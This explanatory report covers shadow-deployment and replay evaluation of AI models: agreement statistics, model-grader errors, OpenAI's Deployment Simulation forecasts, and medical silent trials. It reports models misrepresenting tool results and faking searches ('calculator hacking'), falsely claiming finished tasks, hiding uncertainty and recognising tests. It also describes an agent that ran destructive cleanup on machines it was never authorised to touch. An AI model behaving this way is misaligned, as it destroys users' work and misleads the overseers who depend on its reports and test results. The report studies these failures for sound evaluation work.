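An agreement rate of 95 percent can mean different things. If both systems approve 60 percent of requests, chance agreement is 0.36 + 0.16 = 52 percent, and kappa is 0.90. If both approve 95 percent, chance agreement is 90.5 percent, and kappa is only 0.47. Out of 10,000 requests, each system then refuses 500, but they both refuse only 250 of the same ones. Positive agreement is 97 percent and negative agreement is 50 percent. A company worried about unfair refusals would learn much more from these two figures than from the overall agreement rate.

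In *Fidelity Probes for Specification--Code Alignment* (2026), a model checked reported defects that human reviewers had also judged. The model matched the reviewers' majority on 15 of 22 findings (68 percent), but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.29.

Kappa depends on how common each answer is, so a kappa from one shop isn't directly comparable with a kappa from another. It also doesn't measure whether either system is right, because two systems that make identical mistakes get a kappa of 1.

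Kappa can be high even when one rater consistently applies a label more often than the other. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) tested whether language models give in to pressure from simulated emergency patients, and compared the labels of a panel of three model graders with those of two doctors on 95 conversations. For the label "appropriate rejection", the panel and one of the doctors had a kappa of 0.771, which the researchers call substantial. But the panel applied the label to 55.8 percent of the conversations and the doctor to 44.2 percent, and McNemar's test gave a p-value of 0.001. These figures are consistent with 11 disagreements, in all of which the panel applied the label and the doctor did not. The company should report each system's approval rate alongside kappa so that readers can see such a difference.

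### When the log contains no failures

Some failures, such as a refund larger than the price of the order, are so serious that the company hopes to see none. Even if the candidate proposes no such refund across 10,000 requests, its true failure rate could still be above zero.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. For 10,000 requests, the 95 percent upper bound is 3/10,000, or 0.03 percent. If the company handles a million requests a year, a log with no failures is still consistent with as many as 300 excessive refunds a year.

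The rule assumes that the requests are independent, that future requests will resemble them, and that someone would have noticed any failure. The last assumption is easy to break. Software can compare every proposed refund with the order price, so n is 10,000 for failures that this check detects. If only an expert can recognise a failure and she reads a random 1,000 cases, n is 1,000 and the bound rises to 0.3 percent.

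Repeated cases break the first assumption. *ToolContractGate* (2026), which tests a program that blocks unsafe tool calls, warns that its 900 records come from 45 constructed cases run in different configurations. With no failures, 900 independent records would give a bound of 0.33 percent, while 45 would give about 6.5 percent. Likewise, if a few hundred regular customers sent most of the refund company's 10,000 requests, the log holds less information than 10,000 independent requests would.

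*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a live shadow run of a program that checks a language model's output for plausible but false content. On the first day, the checker raised a false alarm about a star-rating field that legitimately repeated across about ten sources. The developers fixed the fault the same day, which made the shadow run worthwhile, since the false alarm would have recurred daily in real use. The checker then raised no alarms for 26 days. Assuming the days are independent, this puts an upper bound of about 11 percent on the share of days with a false alarm. It doesn't show that the checker would catch real faults, because a checker that could never raise an alarm would also have had 26 clean days. For that, the developers relied on an offline test in which the checker caught all six planted faults.

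The next section describes attempts to forecast how often a model will misbehave after release.

### Subgroups and late labels

The candidate can lead overall and still be worse for one group of requests. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 requests are in Spanish. On those, only production is right 80 times and only the candidate is right 20 times, so the candidate is six percentage points less accurate. On the other 9,000, only production is right 120 times and only the candidate is right 280 times. The totals are still 200 and 300, so the overall table shows only the candidate's one-point lead.

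The company should choose its subgroups before it looks at the results. If it tests 20 groups in which the systems are equally good, on average one will show a "significant" difference at the 5 percent level by chance. The rule of three also gives a looser bound for small groups. If none of 200 gift card requests fails, the upper bound on the failure rate for gift cards is 1.5 percent, regardless of the results for the other 9,800 requests.

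Disagreement is often concentrated in the cases that matter most. *AskALCF* (2026) describes a support agent for supercomputer users and compares two automatic methods of diagnosing what went wrong in a conversation. The methods, a fixed set of rules and a language model, agreed on 83.7 percent of 2,169 turns. But the rules attributed the problem to the agent's underlying model in 159 turns and the language model did so in 85, so one method's estimate of how often the underlying model was at fault was almost twice the other's.

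Comparing outputs with facts that arrive later is also difficult, because the earliest results may not represent the rest. If reports of fraudulent refunds take up to 90 days to arrive, a company that scores last week's requests today will count most of the fraudulent ones as honest. It should score only requests that are at least 90 days old, so the result will describe the candidate's performance at least three months ago.

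In the homelessness study from the first section, the researchers had to wait a year. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* calculates that the model would have led to help for 17 people the existing process missed. That is a good reason to run the randomised trial the researchers planned next, but the shadow run couldn't show whether rental assistance would have kept those people housed.

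### Free text and sequences of actions

Exact comparison stops working when the candidate writes its own replies. "We have returned $60 to your card" and "Your $60 refund is on its way" are different strings with nearly the same meaning. Two good systems might almost never give identical replies.

The company can avoid much of the difficulty by extracting the parts that have definite answers: whether the reply grants a refund, how much it promises and by what date. Software can compare those directly. A person or a model then only has to judge the rest, such as whether the explanation is clear and polite. This also prevents a grader from passing two similar replies when one promises $60 and the other $600.

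A limit on the average difference between numeric scores, such as the 0.05 in *Harbormaster*, can miss a few large differences. If the scores differed by 0.9 on 1 percent of cases and matched on all the others, the average would be 0.009, well within the limit. The company should also check the largest differences and how many cases switch between approval and refusal.

Requiring an agent's whole sequence of actions to match production is usually too strict. One agent may look up the order and then the stock, while another checks the stock first and gets the same result. Small differences also add up. A candidate that matched production 95 percent of the time at each of five independent steps would match all five only 77 percent of the time.

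Comparing end results is fairer. In the headphones case, the team would compare how much money each agent sent, what it did to the order record and what it told the customer. But an agent can reach the right result in an unacceptable way, for example by opening another customer's records. The team therefore needs to check the agent's steps for forbidden actions, even when it doesn't require a particular sequence of steps.

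*BLINDSPOT* (2026), a safety test for agents that use tools, gives human reviewers roughly what they need for this comparison: the user's request, the tool calls and their results, the relevant data before and after, and the difference between the two. Cases go to a reviewer when, for example, model graders reach materially different verdicts or the evidence supports more than one interpretation. This saves effort, but reviewers may never see cases where all the graders make the same mistake, so they should also check a random sample of the remaining cases.

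### Errors of model graders

Many teams use a second language model as a grader when they have thousands of replies to compare. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) reports a survey in which 74 percent of respondents relied on human checking and 52 percent on model graders, with many using both.

A good grader can come close to an expert on a well-defined task. *SecRespond* (2026) tested agents on responding to computer break-ins and divided each run into checkpoints with written scoring rules. On 60 checkpoints, the graders and a security expert reached a weighted kappa of 0.94 (the weighting penalises near misses less than large ones). Matching an expert is a less demanding standard when experts disagree with each other. In *PRBench* (2025), a test of professional reasoning, two experts had a kappa of 0.589 with each other, and the model graders' agreement with the experts ranged from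 0.535 to 0.605, so the graders agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other.

A model grader can be consistent without being accurate. Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 judgements from 21 model graders. Two of the graders gave nearly the same verdicts every time they saw the same cases, yet favoured answers because of their position. One of them, Qwen 3 8B, was 19 points from an even split between first and second place. The refund company can detect this bias by showing the grader each pair of replies in both orders. It should also test the grader on the company's own refund cases, because a good record elsewhere may not carry over. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of the 21 on one set of test cases and 20th on another.

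The direction of a grader's errors matters as well as their number. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a grader of legal answers agreed with people 88.3 percent of the time. It marked right answers wrong in 10.8 percent of cases and wrong answers right in 0.9 percent. The model's accuracy was therefore 62.1 percent by the grader's marks, compared with 72.0 percent by people's.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) checked automatic labels on agents' replies in business workflows. Two reviewers each confirmed all 60 sampled "grounded" labels, but of the 60 sampled "ungrounded" labels, one reviewer confirmed 32 and the other 30. A team that accepted such flags without checking them might report about twice as many faults as human reviewers would find.

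A harsh grader may still compare two systems fairly if it is equally harsh on both, but its harshness may differ between them. *BenGER* (2026), a test of legal reasoning in German law, found that graders' scores correlated less strongly with experts' scores on answers written by models than on answers written by people. For the correctness of the result, the correlation was 0.62 for models' answers and 0.76 for people's. This is a particular risk when a company compares a candidate model with human staff, because the grader then measures one side less accurately.

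A model grader's reliability also varies with the question it is grading. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025) found that model graders of shopping assistants matched people well on whether the task succeeded, but overestimated how satisfied people were and how helpful they found the assistant. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), a panel of three graders had an overall kappa of 0.74 with human experts, but kappa ranged from 0.34 to 0.97 depending on the criterion. An overall figure can therefore hide weak agreement on particular criteria.

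Graders sometimes make errors because the log is incomplete. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a study of customer service at the online retailer Alibaba, reports kappas above 0.8 for agreement between people and a model grader. Some of the remaining errors occurred in chats whose logs lacked a screenshot or one of the agent's replies. The human reviewers could guess from experience what had happened, while the grader marked the agent down. A refund log that omits customers' photographs of broken goods would probably cause the same kind of error.

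A practical way to correct the automated grader's totals is to have people grade a random sample of both systems' replies. The sample has to include replies that the grader passed, or the faults it missed will not be found.

### Production as its own shadow

Because a model's answers vary between runs, some of the candidate's answers would differ from production's even if the two models were identical. The company can measure this baseline difference by running a second copy of the production model in shadow.

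This kind of comparison predates language models. X's *Diffy* (2015) sends every request to the new version of a program and to two copies of the old one. If the new version differs from the old about as often as the two old copies differ from each other, Diffy ignores the difference. It measures these rates over many requests because a single request can mislead. For example, if each response contains a random yes or no, the two old copies match half the time, and in half of those cases the new version differs from them. A tool that judged each request separately would raise a false alarm on 25 percent of requests.

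If two copies of the refund company's production system disagreed with each other on 400 of the same requests, most of the 500 disagreements between the shadow and production systems would be random variation. McNemar's test would still be useful, because when two equally accurate systems disagree at random, each is right about as often as the other.

In the home-care study, Wang reran the production model on 150 of its recorded requests. It repeated its earlier answer only 72.7 percent of the time, while the candidate model matched production's recorded answers 91.3 percent of the time. Wang infers that the candidate, which is smaller, may be more consistent, which is plausible.

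However, the two figures are hard to reconcile. If the record and the second run were independent runs of the same system, a candidate could do no better than give production's more likely answer to every request. With two possible answers and a self-agreement of 72.7 percent, that strategy would match the record at most 84 percent of the time. Even at the top of the margin of error for self-agreement, the maximum is about 88 percent. The second run therefore probably didn't reproduce live conditions faithfully. Wang had also dropped recorded rejections that lacked a certain kind of justification, which may have made the remaining record easier to predict. Running a copy of production in shadow at the same time as the candidate, with the same inputs and settings, would avoid most of this doubt.

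### Numbers from live comparisons

Most of these figures come from stored cases. Live shadow comparisons with published numbers are harder to find and tend to be small. *From Conventional Multi-Vendor Failover to Adaptive API Routing*, for example, includes only three sample records for its routing test, too few for a meaningful agreement rate.

Lo's post *Shadow Evaluations* describes a feature of LiteLLM, software that passes requests to language models. The feature tests a router that sends each request to whichever model seems adequate, often a cheaper one. It copies a sample of live requests to the router, and a model grader compares the router's answers with the current model's without knowing which is which. In a run on the company's own traffic, the router "matched or beat" the current model on 88.1 percent of 143 responses, and the grading cost $1.55.

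The headline figure of 88.1 percent combines wins and ties, which the feature reports separately. The grader preferred the current model on 17 responses and either preferred the router or saw no difference on 126. If the 126 were 120 ties and 6 wins, the current model would be better, by 17 to 6. If they were 76 ties and 50 wins, the router would be clearly better.

The sample has only 143 responses, so the true share on which the grader would prefer the current model could be from about 8 to 18 percent. The figures also come from a vendor writing about its own product, and Lo doesn't report comparing the grader's judgments with people's. The default grader, Claude Sonnet 5, is one of the models the router can choose in the post's sample configuration, so it may sometimes grade its own answer. *SecRespond* found little sign that its graders favoured their own model families, but a company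 could remove this doubt by choosing a different grader.

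## Replaying past conversations through an unreleased model

Engineers can also use replay to forecast how often a new model will misbehave after release. OpenAI does this with past ChatGPT conversations and calls the method *Deployment Simulation*. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) explains how the method works and how accurate its forecasts were. The researchers work at OpenAI, so they could check the forecasts against private records of each model's later responses to users.

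### From an old conversation to a forecast

The researchers randomly sample users' messages from recent conversations, after software has removed identifying details. They delete everything after the sampled message in each conversation, and the candidate model writes the next reply.

If the refund company did this with last month's chats, it would keep the customer's message about her headphones, delete the production system's approval and have the candidate write an answer. The customer got her $60 weeks ago and would never see the new answer.

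An automated audit then searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that aren't yet on the researchers' list. The researchers set a fixed grading instruction for each kind on the list. A grader model, GPT-5 Thinking, applies these instructions to the new replies, and the share it flags for each kind is the forecast. If OpenAI releases the model being tested, the same grader applies the same instructions to the replies that real users received, and the researchers compare the two rates.

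Deployment Simulation, unlike a live shadow run, uses conversations that have already ended, so OpenAI can run it without connecting the candidate model to the live service and can repeat it after every change to the model. But the inputs are older and come from conversations with an older model. The forecast and the later result also come from different conversations, so only their overall rates can be compared.

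The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 that reason before answering. About 700,000 came from two weeks of GPT-5.4 traffic. The researchers included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding agent Codex and any conversation with an attached file, among other things, so the results describe only part of what people do with these models.

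For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine were ways of misleading the user, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The researchers compared the replay with two simpler ways of forecasting. One was OpenAI's existing Challenging Prompts test, which covers nine of the disallowed content categories and uses past conversations chosen because earlier models misbehaved in them. The other was to assume that the new model would misbehave as often as the previous one.

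The easiest thing to forecast is whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Over three releases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and Challenging Prompts did so in 7.

Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were ties, all on extremist content, where the models had passed every challenging prompt and the test therefore predicted no change. Without those three cases, the replay was right in 9 out of 10 and Challenging Prompts in 7. McNemar's test counts only the cases where one method was right and the other wrong. There were five among the full 13, and the replay was right in all of them. If the two methods were equally good, a split that uneven would occur about 6 percent of the time. The replay was probably better, but 13 cases are too few to say by how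 much. With the smaller changes included, the replay was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

The researchers also forecast the rates themselves. They measure error as a factor, so if the true rate is 10, forecasts of 5 and 20 are both wrong by a factor of 2. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5 across the releases. Over 60 forecasts, the correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

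Reusing the rates from the previous model, GPT-5.2, would have predicted GPT-5.4's rates almost as well as the replay did. According to the GPT-5.4 rates that Williams and colleagues published, this would also have given a median error of about 1.5, and a correlation of 0.87 compared with 0.88 for the replay. Some kinds of misbehaviour are consistently more common than others across releases, so any sensible forecast will correlate well with the outcome.

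The researchers preregistered the hypothesis that the replay would beat the previous model's rates, but the results didn't support it. The replay came closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the replay about two-thirds of the time.

Williams and colleagues explain that GPT-5.4 behaved much like GPT-5.2 in many categories, which left little change to forecast. The replay was closer than the simpler method, which predicts no change, in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Looking only at the 11 puts the simpler method at a disadvantage, because its forecast is wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in all of them. Nobody knows before a release which categories will change.

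These are some of the individual forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in production | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating what a tool returned | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

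In the first row, misstatements about tools tripled, and the replay predicted the new rate almost exactly. The worst failure is in the last row, for *calculator hacking*. This is OpenAI's name for when a model uses the web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had run a search. The replay predicted that this behavior would nearly disappear in GPT-5.4, but it more than tripled. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

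Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release they made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before any of them looked at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they found and corrected two mistakes in the baselines, both of which had favoured their method. Against Challenging Prompts, the p-value was 0.13 for the March forecasts, 0.006 for the April ones and 0.047 after the corrections. They warn that the corrected result doesn't count as confirmation. The March forecasts, the only ones made entirely before release, didn't significantly beat either simpler method.

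Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the audit for new kinds of misbehaviour detected it when the researchers later ran the audit on a simulation of that release. For GPT-5.4, an audit of real traffic found nothing new. The researchers conclude that no new kind of misbehaviour occurred in more than about 0.003 percent of conversations. At that rate, a behaviour should appear about 20 times in 700,000 conversations, and they assume that the audit detects any behaviour that appears at least ten times. The evidence for that assumption is weak, because the audit's only success was with a fairly common behaviour.

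### Errors from the replay and errors from old conversations

A forecast can be wrong because the replay differs from the live service, or because people have different conversations with the new model than they had with the old one. After GPT-5.4's release, the researchers could separate the two by replaying GPT-5.4 on openings from its own traffic. The total error is then a product of two ratios:

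forecast / actual rate = (replay on new openings / actual rate) × (forecast / replay on new openings)

The first ratio compares the same model on the same kind of conversation, so apart from chance, it measures only the fault in the replay. The second compares two replays of the same model, so it measures only the effect of using old openings.

The largest errors came mostly from the replay. With a perfect replay, the worst error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21, so faults in the replay must account for a factor of at least eight. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from that used in production, a problem they have since addressed. This is plausible, since calculator hacking consists of misusing the browser and could easily depend on how the replay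 provides one.

The two errors can also cancel out. If the replay makes a behaviour look half as common and the old openings make it look twice as common, the forecast will be exactly right by luck. Replaying the current production model on its own traffic before each release would show the first error.

Old openings caused smaller errors, but those errors may be harder to fix. For the typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week within one release than from one release to the next. OpenAI changed the models' instructions during those weeks, which may explain part of this variation. The researchers had sampled from a long period and now think the most recent conversations might have been better. Even recent conversations can't include requests that users will make only once a new tool exists.

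The candidate also writes only one reply per conversation. The earlier replies came from the old model, so the candidate never has to continue from its own mistakes, and the replay can't show how users would respond to it. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the estimates. That result may hold for misbehaviour that fits in one reply, such as a false claim about a tool, but it is less convincing for encouraging emotional dependence, which can build up over a long conversation. The forecast for that category was a third of the actual rate, although the researchers don't attribute the error to the single-turn limit.

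### Whether the model can tell that it is being tested

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will look safer than it is. According to OpenAI, evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

Williams and colleagues measured it in three ways, using GPT-5.2. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each finished transcript came from real use or a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for *metagaming*, which is reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee it.

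| Measure | Real conversations | Simulated conversations | Traditional evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copy classified the transcript as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentioned an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% in alignment evaluations, none in the others |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |

The traditional evaluations included coding problems, competition mathematics and scenarios meant to tempt a model into deception. They were easy to recognise as tests, often from their format alone, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py". The real conversations that the copy mistook for tests were mostly from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

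The classification figures show that simulated conversations look no more like tests than real ones do. They don't show that a model couldn't tell the two apart, because the copy judged each transcript separately and never had to pick the real one from a pair. GPT-5.2 was also continuing conversations it had begun itself, whereas in an actual forecast a new model continues an older model's conversation and might notice the difference in style.

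The low rates in the model's reasoning are weaker evidence, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared 200 prompts from real chats with 200 test prompts and found that the models' internal activity distinguished the two. Yet more than 93.9 percent of responses contained no sign of awareness. This result is a good argument for using real conversations, but it also means a developer can't rule out awareness by searching for statements about it.

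Other groups have begun to measure evaluation awareness in similar ways. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the model mentioned being tested in its developers' safety evaluations and in real use, and cites Williams and colleagues for the method. The rates were similar except in the jailbreak evaluation, which uses prompts designed to get around the model's safety training. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) provides 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones for measuring how well a model tells them apart. If a developer released simulated conversations, an outside group could add them to such a set.

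### Simulating an agent's tools

Replay is harder for agents, since one coding session can involve hundreds of tool calls. Williams and colleagues had a second language model simulate the tools' outputs, and tested this on about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI employees. GPT-5.5 was the candidate model. GPT-5.4 had run the original sessions and also simulated the tools.

They gave the simulator four aids:

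- The original session. If the candidate makes the same call as the old model, the simulator can return the same result, including any temporary failure of the service.
- A copy of the code as it stood at the time. The simulator can run commands on it and return the real results, provided they don't need the network.
- A searchable database of tool calls and replies from other sessions, which shows what a given tool's replies usually look like.
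- Read-only access to network services, which helps it work out what a network request would have returned.

To test how realistic the simulation was, the researchers showed another GPT-5.4 model two endings to the same session, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6 percent of the time without the aids and 49.5 percent of the time with all four, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

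However, the 49.5 percent result may depend as much on the judge as on the simulator. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), one of the safety reports the company publishes with new models, the newer GPT-5.6 Sol judged a similar test and picked the simulated ending 42 percent of the time. A stronger judge may notice more, though the candidate and the sessions had also changed.

A realistic reply can still be wrong, as Liu and colleagues found with tool calls that change data. OpenAI's simulator avoids part of this problem by running commands on a real copy of the code. The original session becomes less useful once the candidate's actions differ from those in it.

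Replaying GPT-5.4 on its own sessions with simulated tools gives better evidence of accuracy. The model misbehaved at rates similar to those in the real sessions, a match OpenAI described as "just about, within error bars".

*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a related method at the bank Nubank, which tests customer service agents in simulated conversations with synthetic tool replies. A batch of 100 conversations takes less than ten minutes. The tests caught failed tool calls and a server set up without the component that reads tool calls. Most of the engineering work went into connecting the simulation to the bank's systems, and the simulated tools needed continual updating to match the real ones. Nubank uses the simulation to screen out bad versions but bases its deployment decisions on results with live customers.

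### A version for outside auditors

Independent researchers don't have OpenAI's logs, so Williams and colleagues also tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations. Its creators gave people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024, and the users agreed to have their chats published. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply for 100,000 of these conversations.

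The average error with WildChat was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 with recent private conversations. Predictions based on WildChat of which of two models would misbehave less in a given category were right 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. An auditor could use WildChat to learn roughly which problems are common in a model, but would often be wrong about which of two models has less of a given problem.

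Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning either. For the misalignment categories, hiding it from the grader raised the average error from 2.5 to 3.1, which wasn't a statistically significant difference. The effect probably depends on the category. A companion post, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), found that the error rose most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled. That is unsurprising, since a grader can hardly tell that a model hid its doubts without seeing them.

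WildChat is a poor guide to agents' behavior. In the same post, errors were about 37 times as large for the six categories most connected with agents' work as for the others. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3 percent consisted only of a greeting.

Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four companies, with an OpenAI model as judge. For the 11 models that appeared in both rankings, the order closely matched one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes situations. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that ordinary chats may reveal something about dangerous behaviour, or that Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect ordinary faults. They acknowledge that their judge may favour OpenAI's models, although switching to another OpenAI judge hardly changed the ranking. A judge from another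 company would have tested this better.

### How OpenAI has used the forecasts

OpenAI has reported such forecasts in several system cards. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) described the method as "still experimental" and warned that its estimates were sometimes significantly biased. By July, OpenAI was forecasting GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour by comparing simulations of Sol and GPT-5.5, which removes any bias that affects both simulations equally. OpenAI predicted a 40 percent increase in disallowed sexual content, from 0.05 to 0.07 percent of replies, and a similar decrease in harmful replies about mental health. It accepted a 10 percent chance of a false alarm in each category and didn't correct for testing many categories, so one of these changes could be due to chance.

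The same card reports that OpenAI couldn't fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts because it had changed the simulation too much since making them. This is a serious weakness, since the method's main attraction is that its forecasts can be checked against what happens later. OpenAI could avoid this problem by keeping the old version of the simulation until it has scored the forecasts.

The simulation of Sol also contained no calculator hacking. After the failure with GPT-5.4, that result is reassuring only if the new simulation reproduces the behaviour in a model known to show it.

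The forecast for Sol as a coding agent was more accurate. It predicted that Sol would take more actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to than GPT-5.5 had, and monitoring of real use inside OpenAI found an increase of similar size. *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, by the analyst firm Futurum Group, reports that the later GPT-6 Astra produced about half as many serious warnings as Sol in a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. OpenAI cautions in an update to the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings.

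No outside group appears to have repeated the forecasts. Another developer could do so with its own production logs, which would show whether the method works beyond OpenAI's models and users.

### What the forecasts measure

Deployment Simulation can't measure very rare behaviour. OpenAI puts the limit in its experiments at about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a million replays, and by the rule of three, its absence wouldn't rule out a rate that low. The researchers suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for it, but this won't reveal a failure that depends on a tool no past conversation included. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi describes the problems OpenAI measured on ordinary prompts as "fully mundane". OpenAI recommends continuing to attack its models deliberately and to run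 targeted tests for rare, severe failures.

The forecast also depends on what the grader flags. If the grader misses a certain kind of lie both before and after release, the forecast will look accurate even though the predicted and observed rates are both too low. Grading several categories depends on the model's written reasoning showing what it intended, and future models may reason less openly.

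Even a perfect forecast would show only how often a model produces a given kind of output. For example, OpenAI estimated that about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.6 Sol would violate its harassment policy. This figure doesn't account for other safeguards, which might block some of those replies, or for how the rest would affect readers.

The difference is clearest for agents. During real use inside OpenAI, a user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines. It couldn't find them, so it ran destructive cleanup on three others without asking, and it later acknowledged that someone's unsaved work might be gone. In a replay with simulated tools, the grader could give the same warning about the same commands, but nobody would lose any work.

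## Silent trials in medicine

Medical researchers treat the silent trial, their form of shadow deployment, as a separate stage of research between testing a model on old records and letting clinicians use it. They hide the model's predictions from clinicians during the trial and later compare them with what happened to the patients. *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) lists "silent evaluation", "shadow trial" and "shadow evaluation" as other names for a silent trial.

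### Why researchers hide the predictions

A model that does well on old records often does worse on new patients, and its mistakes can injure them. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of the Epic Sepsis Model, which many hospitals had already adopted when outside researchers found that it predicted sepsis poorly. The paper also points out that live data may arrive late or incomplete, which a test on finished records won't show.

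Hiding the predictions also makes their accuracy easier to measure. Suppose a model flags a child as likely to develop a blood clot, the doctor gives a blood thinner, and no clot forms. The prediction may have been right, but the records will make it look like a false alarm. *Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model* (Walsh, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) says that a model's performance becomes difficult to assess once it prompts clinicians to act.

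Researchers keep clinicians blind to the predictions in several ways. Kwong and colleagues had a separate research team record the model's predictions while the clinical team treated patients as usual. Walsh and colleagues ran their model inside the record system of Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, where it calculated a risk at the start of each visit but triggered no alert. The definition of the silent stage in *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* requires that no output enter the medical record. This is sensible, because any clinician who opened the record could otherwise see the prediction. Whoever decides what the right answer was should also be blind to the predictions, like the expert in the refund example.

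Blinding prevents doctors from acting on a model's predictions, even when they are correct. During the Vanderbilt run, 85 patients made recorded suicide attempts, and their doctors never saw the risks the model had calculated. The researchers withheld the predictions because nobody had yet tested the model outside research systems, so they didn't know whether showing doctors the predictions would help.

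### The infant kidney trial

Hydronephrosis is swelling of the kidney that occurs when urine doesn't drain properly. In some infants it goes away by itself, while others have an obstruction that needs surgery. To tell the two groups apart, doctors typically repeat the ultrasound every three to six months for several years, and may add tests that involve radiation and catheters. Kwong and colleagues, who work mainly at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, had trained a model to distinguish the groups from a single set of ultrasound images. They counted a kidney as obstructed if the child eventually had surgery for it.

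They measured the model by its *area under the curve*, or AUC. The curve plots the share of obstructed kidneys the model flags against the share of unobstructed ones it wrongly flags, as the threshold for flagging varies. The area under it equals the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen obstructed kidney higher than a randomly chosen unobstructed one, counting ties as half. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

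On a random fifth of the original data, the model's AUC was 0.90. The researchers then ran it silently from August to December 2020 on 523 kidney scans from 150 patients, and the AUC was 0.50. At the chosen threshold, the model flagged every kidney as obstructed, including the 387 that were not. The confidence interval for the AUC ran from 0.50 to 0.50, which suggests that the model gave practically every scan the same score.

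The team suspected three causes. The new patients were younger, with an average age of 35 weeks compared with 61 in the original data. More of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side, 42 percent compared with 36. The new images also looked different, even after the same cropping and adjustment, and they were PNG files, while the originals were JPEGs. The team tried correcting for each of these differences.

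| Version of the model | Tested on | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Part of the original data | 0.90 |
| Original | First silent trial | 0.50 |
| Age and side added | First silent trial | 0.51 |
| Age and side added, images saved as JPEG | First silent trial | 0.85 |
| Images saved as JPEG only | First silent trial | 0.84 |
| Retrained, with age and side | Second silent trial | 0.91 |
| Retrained, images only | Second silent trial | 0.92 |

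The file format accounted for nearly all of the failure. Adding the patient's age and the side of the kidney as inputs raised the AUC by only 0.01, and in the second silent trial the model did slightly better without them.

The 0.91 result is better evidence than the 0.85 result, although the abstract describes them as coming from two independent silent datasets. The researchers reached 0.85 by testing changes on the first silent trial's scans and then scoring the model on the same scans. Only the second trial, with 711 scans from 202 patients, tested the repaired model on data that hadn't guided the repair.

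A model with an AUC of 0.91 can still raise many false alarms. In the second trial, the version with age and side caught 97 percent of the 75 obstructed kidneys and correctly cleared 54 percent of the other 636. It flagged about 73 kidneys correctly and 293 wrongly, so four out of five flagged kidneys were not obstructed. The outcome used to score the model is also imperfect. Kwong and colleagues acknowledge that the decision to operate depends partly on the surgeon's judgement and the family's preferences, so a model that predicted an unnecessary operation would be scored as correct.

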